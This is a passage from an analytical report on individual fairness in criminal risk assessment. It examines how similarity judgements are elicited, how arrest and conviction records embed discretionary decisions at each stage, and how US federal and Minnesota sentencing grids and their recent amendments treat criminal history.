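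Shah does not treat the difference between the panels as established, although Black participants seem to tolerate smaller gaps. The 95% interval for the difference in the stricter limits runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero. The panels also judged different defendants, so even a clear difference might have come from the cases rather than the participants. Participants also could not reject a pair as dissimilar, because they were told in the instructions that an earlier phase had confirmed the similarity.

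The standards restrict only comparisons within each racial group. Shah points out that a tool could give everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1 without breaking these standards. Preventing this would require asking people to compare defendants across groups.

A model can be made to meet a limit on score gaps without changing any labels. Shah took a model whose scores broke the participants' limits for 22% of similar pairs and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. After that, no sampled pair broke the limits. But every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so with a cut-off there, each defendant kept the same label and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. Complying in this way would not help someone who objects to Baker's high-risk label, and it made the scores much less informative about risk.

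### Moving from one panel's standard to another's

If a county replaces its panel, or adopts a tool from elsewhere, the tool's scores may have to meet a new standard. Shah measures the size of the adjustment by the largest change in any one person's score. In Shah's example, a tool gives four people scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12, which have been multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. The old panel allows neighbouring scores to differ by up to 4. New panel A wants the first two scores to be within 2 points of each other, and the last two as well. New panel B wants this only for the middle two.

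| Standard to meet | New scores | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1, 3, 9, 11 | 1 |
| Panel B | 0, 5, 7, 12 | 1 |
| Panel A and the old panel | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 2 |
| Panels A and B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 |

Meeting panel A's standard alone pushes the middle two people 6 points apart, which breaks the old panel's limit of 4. The county can meet both standards, but then somebody's score must change by twice as much as under panel A's standard alone. If the county doesn't yet know which new panel it will answer to and wants scores that satisfy either, somebody's score must change by three times as much. The limits add up along the chain, so the first and last people may be at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points apart. They start 12 points apart, so each has to move by 3.

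For any set of people, let h be the current scores, and let ρ(u, v) be the smallest total of the limits along any chain of comparisons linking u to v. The smallest possible value of the largest change is

½ · max [|h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v)],

where the maximum is over all pairs, and the answer is zero if no pair exceeds its limit. Shah proves that for n people, keeping the old standard can multiply the cost of meeting a known new one by up to n/2, rounded down. Satisfying every standard that might apply can multiply it by up to n − 1. The example reaches both limits with four people. These are worst cases, and the factor is smaller when no panel sets very tight limits, because a long chain then allows a large gap anyway.

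### Learning from pairs without naming features

The surveys above specify the features in advance. Researchers can instead collect people's judgements about pairs and train a model to be consistent with them, without asking which features people used.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a similarity metric from the answers of 20 people who had served on juries. The jurors estimated how likely each of 200 Broward defendants was to reoffend, and the researchers treated defendants with similar estimates as similar. Like the analysis of Dressel and Farid's 400 respondents, this method uses predictions of crime as judgements of fairness. But jurors who agree about risk can disagree about the right outcome. For defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, one juror granted bail in 76.5% of cases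 and another in none.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked directly how pairs of people should be treated. For each pair, a respondent can require equal treatment, require that one be treated at least as well as the other, or allow any difference. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate predictor of rearrest that meets these requirements. If the respondent wants two people treated equally, their chances of a high-risk label may differ by no more than γ, a tolerance that the designer sets.

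They tried the equal-treatment part on 43 undergraduates, each of whom judged 50 random pairs from ProPublica's file. The students wanted equal treatment in 1,432 cases, about two-thirds of the total. Meeting their standards reduced accuracy by very different amounts. For some students, the algorithm could greatly reduce violations with little loss of accuracy. For others, it could do so only by mixing its best predictions with random ones, which pushed the error rate from 32% towards 50%. Accuracy generally fell more for students who wanted more pairs treated equally, but even among those who chose about 16 pairs, the error rate varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

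With this method, people do not have to set weights or cut-offs, or even have a rule. It can also capture views that a list of allowed features cannot. In the pair Jung and colleagues print, a white man of 25 has six priors and a Black man of 29 has ten, and both face felony charges. A student who thinks police arrest Black people too readily could ask for the two men to be treated equally. A rule based only on priors and charge degree could not make that adjustment, because it ignores race.

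But the answer does not show the student's reason. Another student might want the same two men treated equally because six and ten priors both seem like a lot. The algorithm gets the same constraint from both students, although they would disagree about two white men, one with one prior and the other with five.

Pairwise answers can also commit people to conclusions they didn't choose. Suppose a student wants Adams and Baker treated equally, and Baker and Cole too, but would allow a difference between Adams and Cole. If γ is 0, the model must treat all three alike. If γ is 0.1, the chances for Adams and Cole may differ by at most 0.2, because the limits add up along the chain, as in Shah's example.

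Jung and colleagues stress that the students were not people COMPAS affects, so the results should not be used to change the tool. They were testing whether the method works, and they suggest that someone could repeat the study with prisoners.

### The fairness graph

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, store such judgements in a fairness graph. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people who are equally deserving. Their method then replaces each person's features x with a shorter list of numbers, z. It chooses z to minimise

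(1 − γ) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wˣᵢⱼ + γ Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wᶠᵢⱼ.

Wˣ is large for pairs of people with similar features, and Wᶠ is 1 for pairs the graph joins and 0 for all other pairs. The first sum keeps people with similar records close together, and the second pulls equally deserving people together even if their records differ. Here γ is the weight on the graph, not a tolerance. An ordinary prediction model then uses z in place of the original features. The method needs judgements only for people in the training data, so a court would not need new ones for each defendant.

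Lahoti and colleagues built a graph of neighbourhoods from residents' ratings of local safety. They used no human judgements for the COMPAS data because they considered it virtually impossible for a person to compare Black defendants with others without bringing in historical bias. Instead, they ranked defendants by COMPAS score within each of the two groups and linked people in the same band of their own group's ranking. For example, someone in the riskiest tenth of Black defendants would count as equal to someone in the riskiest tenth of the others.

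This choice largely determines the result. Each band contains the same share of each group, so a tool that treats people in the same band alike must label both groups high-risk at the same rate. Lahoti and colleagues report nearly equal rates of high-risk predictions, but their graph already had statistical parity built in. They acknowledge that the graph treats people in matching bands as equal whatever their true risk. The graph also uses COMPAS's ranking within each group. If COMPAS wrongly ranks Baker above Diaz, who has the same charge and number of priors, the graph can put them in different bands.

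### What the display still decides

Even when respondents judge the pairs, someone has to choose which facts to show them. Respondents can't distinguish between two defendants whose displayed facts are identical. Only the displayed facts can therefore be counted as legitimate features, although nobody has called them a list of candidates.

| Study | Facts shown about each defendant | Race |
|---|---|---|
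| Nguyen and colleagues | Charge class, offence type, arrests, convictions; age group or sex in some groups | Shown to one group |
| Shah | Age, sex, charge degree and description, criminal history | Left off the profiles, but the first study's heading named the group |
| Jung and colleagues | Age, sex, charge degree, priors, three counts of juvenile offences | Shown |

The choice about race changes what respondents can express. Jung and colleagues' students could discount a Black defendant's priors relative to a white defendant's, but Shah's participants could not, because they never compared defendants across racial groups. If the two studies had produced different similarity standards, part of the difference might have come from the forms rather than from people's views.

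The way a study presents a record also limits what participants can know about it. Nguyen and colleagues listed arrests and convictions separately, so a participant could give more weight to convictions. Jung and colleagues gave only the number of priors, so a student who saw "10" could not tell whether the man had committed ten burglaries or police had stopped him ten times with a small amount of drugs.

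## What prior counts and charge degrees record

A prior count of 10 means that officials recorded ten offences against someone, not that the person committed ten. An offence becomes a prior only if somebody notices it, police arrest a suspect and, where only convictions count, a prosecutor and a court act on the arrest. The chance of that is a product of chances:

P(prior ∣ offence) = P(detection) × P(arrest ∣ detection) × P(charge ∣ arrest) × P(conviction ∣ charge).

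A count of arrests stops after the second factor. At every step, somebody has discretion.

| Step | Who has discretion | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Victims, witnesses and police commanders | Whether to call the police, and where to patrol |
| Arrest | Police officers | Whether to arrest, and which offence to write down |
| Charging | Prosecutors | Whether to file charges, and how serious to make them |
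| Plea bargain | Prosecutors, defendants and their lawyers | Which charges remain, and which facts both sides accept |
| Conviction | Judges and juries | Guilt, in the few cases that go to trial, and whether to accept the agreed facts |
| Database entry | Clerks, probation officers and the makers of the data set | Which courts' records to include, and what counts as one prior |

Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, show how much discretion US prosecutors have over charges. In one example, police find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary. A five-year mandatory minimum applies if the prosecutor alleges that the burglary was a crime of violence, that the gun was legally a firearm and that the man carried it in relation to the burglary. A lenient prosecutor can ignore the gun and charge only the burglary. About 97% of federal convictions come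 from guilty pleas, so a trial seldom tests that choice.

### Arrests for violent crime

Arrest figures are easiest to check for violent crime, because the victim has often seen the offender. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared US arrest figures with a national survey in which people describe crimes against them, whether or not they called the police. The table gives the share of Black people in each category.

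| | All nonfatal violent crime | Rape, robbery and aggravated assault |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Offenders whom victims described | 28.9% | 35.9% |
| The same, only for crimes reported to police | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| People arrested | 33.0% | 36.1% |

The Black share of arrests does not differ significantly from either of the victims' figures. Hispanic people made up 12% of offenders in serious crimes reported to police but 21% of arrests, a much larger disparity. Part of that gap may be because victims can't always tell whether an attacker is Hispanic. The survey also relies on victims' impressions of race, and Beck had to leave out the 14% of incidents in which victims gave no race or ethnicity.

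National shares can match even if the chance of arrest varies from one offence to the next. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, therefore examined individual incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept those with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how many led to an arrest.

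| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, contrary to the usual worry about arrest records. At these rates, there is one arrest for about every three recorded robberies by white offenders and about every five by Black offenders. The rates also differ widely between offences, so a clean record is much weaker evidence that someone has never committed a rape than that they have never committed a murder. Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk tools may severely underestimate reoffending by sex offenders.

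Most of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from differences between places. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Police in Memphis made arrests in only 26% of cases, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis had 51% of the state's cases with Black offenders but only 5% of those with white offenders. Within each city, the two groups had similar arrest rates. The gap is therefore a bigger problem for a developer who trains one tool on the whole state than for a judge who compares two Memphis defendants.

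Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The incident records lack the details about cooperation with the police needed to distinguish between these explanations.

When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, the people involved and the police agency, white offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery than Black offenders, but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault. There was no significant difference for murder or rape. These estimates are unstable. For simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, for example, white offenders seemed less likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that such a model can't isolate the effect of race. They also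 cite a study by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when Black and white people committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. That comparison holds the place and the victim fixed, but the offenders may have played different parts in the crime.

### Drug and traffic arrests

Few people report a drug sale they took part in, so police find most drug offences by looking for them. Fogliato and colleagues cite "ample evidence" that racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for offences that police actively pursue, such as drug and traffic offences. Rehavi and Starr are more cautious about the research on police stops. They write that studies in many settings point to possible bias against minority suspects, but that scholars dispute whether it comes from prejudice or from officers' assumptions about who is likely to be carrying contraband.

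Rehavi and Starr found in one check that, in federal drug cases from 2001 to 2003, Black and white men with the same arrest offence and similar backgrounds had the same quantity of drugs on average. But the check covers only people agents had caught, so it doesn't measure how many others escaped notice.

A prior count that totals all these offences may therefore contain errors in opposite directions. It may understate robberies by Black defendants and overstate their share of drug offences. The mix of offences determines which error is larger, but the Broward file's `priors_count` column gives only the total.

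### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that all 2,000 have committed exactly five similar offences. Police detect each offence with probability q, which is 60% in group A and 30% in group B, and every detected offence becomes one prior. The chance that a person has at least three priors is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵,

which is 68.3% in group A and 16.3% in group B.

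| Recorded priors | People in A | People in B | Label under "3+ priors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 317 | 837 | Not high risk |
| 3–5 | 683 | 163 | High risk |

The rule passes conditional statistical parity on recorded priors, because it labels everyone in the bottom row and nobody in the top row. If the auditor could hold actual offences fixed instead, the rule would fail by 52 percentage points. A detection rate twice as high has produced more than four times as many high-risk labels. Lowering the cut-off for group B would not close the gap either, because the rule would label 47% of the group at a cut-off of two priors and 83% at a cut-off of one.

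Testing the rule against rearrest would make it look sound. Suppose everyone commits one more offence and detection rates stay the same. Then 54% of people with 3+ priors are rearrested, compared with 38% of the others. Prior count seems to predict behaviour, although all 2,000 people behave identically. It doesn't predict rearrest within either group, but it does across the two groups combined because most people with long records belong to the group that police watch more closely.

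An analyst can't detect the mistake from the records alone. If the number of offences per person follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ, and police detect each offence independently with probability q, then the number of priors follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λq. An average of five offences with a 60% detection rate therefore produces the same distribution of priors as an average of ten with a 30% rate. An analyst who sees that group A's records are twice as long as group B's can't tell whether group A's members offended twice as often or police caught them twice as often.

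To separate λ from q, researchers need a count of offences that doesn't depend on arrests. Victim surveys cover only crimes with a surviving victim who will talk about them. Police incident files leave out crimes that nobody reported, and some agencies may also omit incidents that led to no arrest. Self-reports depend on people's honesty. Observational studies can therefore estimate arrests per reported crime, but not arrests per crime committed. For drug offences, even arrests per reported crime are hard to estimate.

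The same doubt affects any fairness measure that uses rearrest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who are more likely to be rearrested after a crime look more criminal in the data, whatever the reason. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied 14 standard data sets and judged that in 69% of them the recorded outcome was a flawed substitute for the one that matters. They then assumed various amounts of error and calculated how far each fairness measure could be from its true value. Statistical parity was the least sensitive to these errors, because it uses no recorded outcome, and predictive parity was the most sensitive. In the example above, an auditor would measure the 52-point gap in labels correctly, but would need to know the detection rates to see that the groups' conduct was equal.

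### Counting arrests or convictions

A rule's result can depend on whether it counts arrests or convictions as priors. Nguyen and colleagues printed the records of two Maryland defendants, who each had 15 arrests but only one or two convictions. Under "3+ priors", they are high risk if the rule counts arrests but not if it counts only convictions.

An arrest count includes people whom police arrested by mistake or whose cases prosecutors dropped. A conviction count excludes them, but it also excludes guilty people whose cases failed. If officers arrest members of one group on weaker evidence, more of those cases should fail, and counting convictions would remove some of the excess. Rehavi and Starr found at most slight evidence of this in federal courts, where the conviction rate was 90.6% for white men and an estimated 89.6% for comparable Black men. When about nine in ten arrests lead to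 conviction, the two counts are similar.

Counting convictions does not correct for offences that police never detected. Suppose that in the example above, courts convict 80% of the people arrested in each group. Each offence then has a 48% chance of becoming a prior in group A and a 24% chance in group B. The rule now labels 46% of group A and 9% of group B. Fewer people get the label, but people in group A are about five times as likely to get it as people in group B, up from about four times.

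State courts can also create a racial gap in prior convictions. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Racial Disparities in Plea Bargaining in Dane County 2000-2006* (2017), a commentary on research discussed below, reports that among people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no prior convictions, 58% of white defendants and 39% of Black defendants avoided conviction for any offence that could carry jail. If a later court counts only such convictions, 42% of the white group and 61% of the Black group will have one. These percentages are unadjusted, so differences in the offences may explain part of the gap.

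Some conduct never reaches a database. The commentary also describes a two-month study of juvenile cases in the county. Black teenagers usually first appeared in the records for minor misdemeanours, while white teenagers often first appeared for a felony. Those involved thought that the white teenagers had misbehaved before, but that police had warned and released them or suburban municipal courts had handled their cases. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it shows how two people with the same history of conduct could arrive in adult court with different prior counts.

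### How prosecutors choose the charge

Charge degree reflects a prosecutor's decision as well as a defendant's conduct. To study that decision, a researcher needs a measure of conduct that does not depend on the prosecutor, so Rehavi and Starr used the offence that officers recorded at arrest. They linked the files of four federal agencies to follow 36,659 Black and white men, all US citizens, from arrests in fiscal years 2006 to 2008 through to sentencing. The main sample left out drug, child pornography and immigration cases.

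They then compared men with the same arrest offence, criminal history, age, education and federal district. Prosecutors charged 97.9% of white men and 97.6% of comparable Black men, but the charges differed in severity. Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence (12.4% faced one, compared with 7.5% of white men). Black men's sentences were about 9% longer, and the decision to file mandatory minimum charges could account for more than half of that gap.

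Many fair-outcome rules would miss this disparity because a felony with a mandatory minimum and a felony without one both count as "felony". A finer scale of charge degree would distinguish the two, and so would bring the disparity into the rule.

The main objection is that the arrest offence may not capture what happened. If officers understated Black suspects' conduct, prosecutors who charged it accurately would seem harsh. Rehavi and Starr think officers more likely overstated it, since research on policing rarely finds bias in favour of Black suspects. For part of the sample, they also had details from officers' notes, such as whether there was a gun or a child victim. Adding these details did not change the sentencing gap.

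The researchers also had to fill in criminal histories for the 10% of men who were never sentenced for a serious enough offence. Even under the most extreme assumptions about those histories, the gap in sentences stayed between 5% and 11%. Poverty did not explain the gap either, as far as they could measure it. The cases may still have differed in ways that prosecutors could see and the researchers could not. Federal courts handle less than a tenth of US criminal cases, so the figures may not apply to a county like Broward.

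An auditor who holds charge degree fixed cannot detect any disparity introduced at charging. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, make this criticism of earlier sentencing research, which compared defendants whose charges and agreed facts led to the same recommended sentence. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people from each of two groups for the same conduct, and prosecutors file the more serious charge against 124 people in one group and 75 in the other. A rule that flags everyone facing the more serious charge passes conditional statistical parity given the charge, just as "3+ priors" passed it given recorded priors.

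### Plea bargaining and the first conviction

A prosecutor can also reduce a charge after filing it. Berdejó (2018), in *Criminalizing Race*, compared initial charges with final convictions in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2000 to 2006. The study covered more than 30,000 cases, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Research Finds Evidence of Racial Bias in Plea Deals*. Prosecutors dropped or reduced the most serious initial charge 25% more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. The disparity remained after adjustment for the type of crime, prior convictions, sex, age and other charges in the case.

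The gap was largest for misdemeanours and minor felonies. Among people with no prior convictions whose initial charge was a minor felony, 59% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants had all their felony charges dropped. Berdejó found similar outcomes for both groups in severe felony cases. He also found that Black and white defendants with prior convictions were treated similarly, although the Wisconsin commentary reports substantial gaps between them in misdemeanour cases. Berdejó suggests that when prosecutors know little about a defendant, they may use race as a proxy for the likelihood of further crime.

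This pattern matters for prior counts because a disparity among first-time defendants carries over into their later records. In the minor felony cases, 41% of white defendants and 52% of Black defendants still faced a felony charge after bargaining. If they return to court, a larger share of the Black defendants will have a felony conviction. Prosecutors who treat everyone with the same record alike will still pass on the earlier difference. The charge-degree column in the Broward file describes the charge that led to the risk score, so a later plea bargain should not change it, but the bargain can change the record that the next court sees.

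According to the Wisconsin commentary, local judges and prosecutors object that state court records omit juvenile cases and convictions elsewhere, which prosecutors may know about and which could justify different treatment. The commentary argues that nobody can check a claim about hidden records. It also objects that Dane County has some of the widest racial disparities in the country and is a poor guide to other places. Access to a lawyer may matter too, because people there who faced misdemeanour charges and could not afford a lawyer did not get one free.

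In *Study's Data Show Racial Disparity in Plea Bargaining Outcomes*, Gilna reports on 907 felony cases that public defenders handled in one large county in Florida, the state where Broward is. Black defendants were less likely to plead guilty and could expect a smaller benefit if they did.

Comparing defendants only by race can hide differences between men and women. In *Gender Disparities in Plea Bargaining* (2019), Berdejó found that women in Wisconsin were about 20% more likely than men to have their main charge dropped or reduced. White women got reductions more than twice as often as Black men, while white men and Black women had similar rates, between those two.

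### Experiments that vary or hide race

A randomised experiment can avoid unseen differences between cases. For *Race and Class*, Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave each prosecutor one of five versions of a written case. The versions differed in what they revealed about the defendant's race and social class. According to ScienceBlog's *Prosecutors' race, class bias may not drive criminal justice disparities*, the prosecutors' decisions did not differ between versions, which surprised the researchers.

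The result counts against the view that prosecutors generally respond to race itself, but it does not contradict Rehavi and Starr. All the prosecutors in the experiment read the same facts, so any difference in how police write up real suspects could not affect their decisions. Prosecutors may also take more care in a study than in a crowded office. Robertson suggests that public attention and training may already have made prosecutors more careful by 2017 and 2018, when the experiment took place.

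Race-blind charging is meant to create similar conditions in real cases. The Computational Policy Lab, a university research group, built software that removes race-related information from police reports, and tested it on thousands of cases in San Francisco and Yolo County. The group reports in *Blind charging* that the software hides race nearly as well as is theoretically possible. California then made the practice compulsory from 1 January 2025. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires prosecutors to assess a case from redacted police reports and criminal histories before they carry out the ordinary assessment. Law360 (2025) found that some offices had missed the deadline, and several of them blamed a lack of money or technical problems.

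California adopted the policy before a randomised trial had measured its effects. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind* describes plans for such a trial in up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington. The registry entry, *Blind Justice*, gives the trial's dates as January to June 2025 but lists its status as "in development". The pilots show that software can hide race from a prosecutor, but not whether hiding it changes the charges.

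*Justice without Sight*, a critique of the California law, argues that redaction also can't undo racial influences that precede the prosecutor's review. A prosecutor who can't see a defendant's race still sees the offence an officer chose to record and a criminal history that depends on past policing. In the detection example, a race-blind reader would still find three or more priors in the files of 68% of group A and 16% of group B.

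Prosecutors can instead reduce charges for everyone. The American Society of Criminology (2026) describes a study of charging and plea reforms in two jurisdictions. Belén Lowrey-Kinberg, one of the study's researchers, says the findings suggest that general reductions in severity can lessen the disproportionate impact on Black and Hispanic communities. The researchers did not name the jurisdictions, so it is hard to compare the results with other places. Such reforms would also affect fair-outcome rules. If an office starts to charge a common felony as a misdemeanour, the rule "felony and at least two priors" will label fewer people high risk, even though neither the rule nor anyone's conduct has changed.

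## Sentencing grids and risk tools that use offence and record

US courts have used rules of this kind since 1980, when Minnesota became the first state to put sentencing guidelines into effect. The federal guidelines followed in 1987. In both systems, a judge finds the seriousness of the offence on one axis of a grid and the defendant's criminal history on the other. The cell where they meet gives the sentence that a public commission considers appropriate for a typical case. The grid is therefore an official fair-outcome rule, although it assigns months of imprisonment instead of a yes-or-no label.

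### The federal table

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) is a grid of 258 cells, with 43 offence levels and six criminal history categories. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* calls the grid the starting point for every federal sentence and reports that 61,678 people were sentenced under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024. The judge must also weigh other factors listed in law and may choose a sentence outside the grid's range.

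The category depends on points, which reflect how severely earlier courts punished the person. A prison sentence of more than 13 months adds three points, a shorter one of at least 60 days adds two, and most other sentences add one. Someone with a single long sentence can therefore have more points than someone with two convictions and no time in custody. Three rows of the table, in months, show how the points work:

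| Offence level | I (0–1 points) | II (2–3) | III (4–6) | IV (7–9) | V (10–12) | VI (13 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–16 | 12–18 | 15–21 | 21–27 | 27–33 | 30–37 |
| 18 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 57–71 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 63–78 | 70–87 |

At level 20, the longest records roughly double the sentence, and at level 12 they triple the minimum. Each category covers a range of points, so the effect of one more prior depends on how many points the person already has. A one-point prior moves someone with three points from category II to category III, but someone with two points stays in category II.

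### One more prior in Minnesota

The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Grid* (2026) has 11 severity levels and criminal history scores from 0 to "6 or more". Each cell gives a number of months and shows whether the person should serve them in prison. If the recommended sentence is "stayed", the person normally goes on probation, possibly with up to 364 days in a local jail.

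Suppose a court convicts Evans of third-degree assault causing substantial bodily harm, a severity level 5 offence. His earlier felonies are worth two points. He also has three recent gross misdemeanours, which are offences between an ordinary misdemeanour and a felony. Under the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2026 Amendments* (2026), it takes four such convictions to add one point, so his three add nothing.

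| Evans's record | Score | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Two felony points and three gross misdemeanours | 2 | 28 months, stayed |
| Two felony points and four gross misdemeanours | 3 | 33 months in prison |
| Two felony points and eight gross misdemeanours | 3 | 33 months in prison |

The fourth gross misdemeanour adds five months to the sentence in the cell, but it also changes the sentence from probation to prison. Evans would spend at least 22 months in prison, because people in Minnesota serve two-thirds of their sentence there and the rest under supervision. The judge could choose anything from 29 to 39 months without departing from the guidelines. Four more gross misdemeanours would make no difference, because such convictions can add at most one point.

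Both grids preserve the ordering by seriousness, unlike the simulated auditor's rule. Their recommendations also satisfy conditional statistical parity given the two axes, as any rule does given the features it uses, but the sentences judges impose may not satisfy it.

### How much of the racial gap comes from the score?

In 2023, Minnesota held 950 of every 100,000 Black adults in prison and 104 of every 100,000 white adults, a ratio of about 9 to 1. These figures come from the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2026 Report to the Legislature* (2026), which also gives the number of people sentenced for felonies. Courts sentenced Black adults for felonies at 6.3 times the white rate that year. Most of the disparity therefore existed before judges applied the sentencing grid, and decisions at or after sentencing increased the ratio by a factor of about 1.5.

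The Commission's figures for 2024 show what happened at sentencing.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines recommended prison | 34% | 46% |
| Judge chose probation when guidelines recommended prison | 45% | 38% |
| Went to prison | 21% | 30% |

If judges had chosen probation equally often for both groups, the 12-point gap in recommendations would have produced a gap of about 7 points in imprisonment. The difference in how often they chose probation adds about 3 points. The total of 10 is slightly more than the actual gap of 9, partly because a few people go to prison when the guidelines recommend probation.

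So the recommendations account for roughly 70% of the gap in who went to prison, but that figure combines the effects of criminal history, offence severity and mandatory minimum sentences. To isolate the effect of criminal history, an analyst would have to recalculate each Black defendant's recommendation using a criminal history score drawn from white defendants convicted of the same offence. The Commission's totals by race don't allow that calculation.

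*Re-Punished for the Past*, a report by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, argues that criminal records account for a large share of long prison terms. It cites research by the Robina Institute at the University of Minnesota, which found that guidelines greatly increase sentences for people with records, and says the effect is stronger for African Americans. This supports the view that the criminal-history axis widens the racial gap, but a larger average effect on sentence length does not show how much of the gap in imprisonment the axis explains.

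### What judges and prosecutors do with the recommendation

Minnesota judges follow the grid less closely than they once did. In 1982, they sent people to prison about as often as the guidelines recommended. By 2024, the guidelines recommended prison in 38% of cases and judges imposed it in 24%. When the guidelines recommended prison, judges chose probation 41% of the time.

For second-degree assault, they did so in 55% of such cases between 2015 and 2024. Most prosecutors agreed to these departures or did not object, as they did for the other offences with the highest departure rates. An auditor who treated the grid as the correct answer would count all these sentences as errors, even where the prosecution, defence and judge all thought the recommended sentence was wrong for the case.

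Prosecutors also initiate exceptions to mandatory minimum sentences. In the year to June 2025, Minnesota courts convicted 801 people of listed offences in which the court record established that someone had used or illegally possessed a gun. The law sets a minimum prison term for these offences but allows exceptions. County attorneys reported that 472 people received the minimum and 329 did not. Prosecutors had initiated 183 of the exceptions and judges 146. Prosecutors can also change the result through plea bargaining, because Minnesota's severity level depends on the offence of conviction rather than the original charge.

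Departures vary by place as well as by race. The two districts that contain Minneapolis and St Paul had the highest rate of probation in cases where the guidelines recommended prison, at 45%. Most people sentenced in those districts were not white. Geography alone should therefore have made probation more common for Black defendants, but their rate was 7 points lower than that of white defendants. Differences in offences and records may explain this gap.

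Sentence length shows the opposite pattern. Among people who went to prison, 24% of Black defendants and 13% of white defendants got a term well below the recommended one. Geography could plausibly explain the gap here, since the rate of these shorter terms was about 30% in the same two districts and no more than 21% anywhere else. A single statewide comparison by race can therefore hide the difference between the two kinds of departure.

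### Amendment 821: what counts as criminal history

Commissions can also change the grid's results by redefining criminal history. The U.S. Sentencing Commission did this for federal courts with *Amendment 821*, which took effect on 1 November 2023. One part of the amendment reduced "status points", the extra points for committing an offence while on probation, in prison or under another criminal sentence. Anyone in that position used to get two points, but now only people with at least seven other points get any, and they get one.

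The other part lowers the offence level by two for people with no criminal history points at all, unless their offence involved certain aggravating factors. The effect on five people at offence level 20 shows who gains:

| Person | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points from priors, on probation | 41–51 months | 37–46 months |
| 7 points from priors, on probation | 51–63 months | 51–63 months |
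| 8 points from priors, on probation | 63–78 months | 51–63 months |
| No points and no aggravating factor | 33–41 months | 27–33 months |
| 1 point from a prior, not on probation | 33–41 months | 33–41 months |

The person with seven points does not benefit, because both the old total of nine and the new total of eight fall in category IV. Before the amendment, the last two rows had the same range. Now the first minor prior raises the bottom of the range by six months, because it disqualifies the person from the two-level reduction.

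The Commission made both changes retroactive, so people already in prison could ask a court for a shorter sentence. No reduction could take effect before 1 February 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). According to LexBlog (2023), the Commission estimated that 11,495 prisoners could benefit from the change to status points, with an average reduction of 11.7%. Another 7,272 could benefit from the zero-point rule, with an average reduction of 17.6%. FAMM, a group that campaigns for sentencing reform, puts the average reductions at 14 and 15 months respectively in its *Criminal History Retroactivity Explainer* (2023).

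The two parts of the amendment help different groups. FAMM reports that 43% of those eligible under the status-point change were Black and almost 28% were Hispanic. Among those eligible under the zero-point rule, 83.1% were people of colour and nearly 70% were Hispanic, so Black people made up at most about 13%. A rule that favours people without a record helps a group less when more of its members have one.

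These figures forecast who could apply, so they don't show whose sentences fell or whether the amendment narrowed racial gaps. The status-point change reduces the Black share of the total time to be served only if Black prisoners receive more than their existing share of the months removed, so a figure of 43% means little without that comparison.

The November 2025 table has the same six categories and bands of points, but the Commission has continued to revise the offence axis. Its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which take effect on 1 November 2026, remove many increases in offence level, such as the four-level increase for paying a witness to refuse to testify.

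### Minnesota's revision of 2026

Minnesota made broader changes on 1 August 2026. A felony now normally stops counting towards the score after 10 years instead of 15, and a misdemeanour after 7 instead of 10. If Evans's fourth gross misdemeanour were eight years old, it would no longer count, and the recommendation would be probation. Juvenile records no longer add points.

The Commission also took custody status out of the score. Being on probation for an earlier felony usually added a point before the change, but now it adds months to the sentence without affecting the choice between prison and probation. If Evans, with his original score of 2, had been on probation at the time of the assault, he would get five extra months, for a recommended sentence of 33 months, stayed. Under the old rule, an extra point would have meant 33 months in prison.

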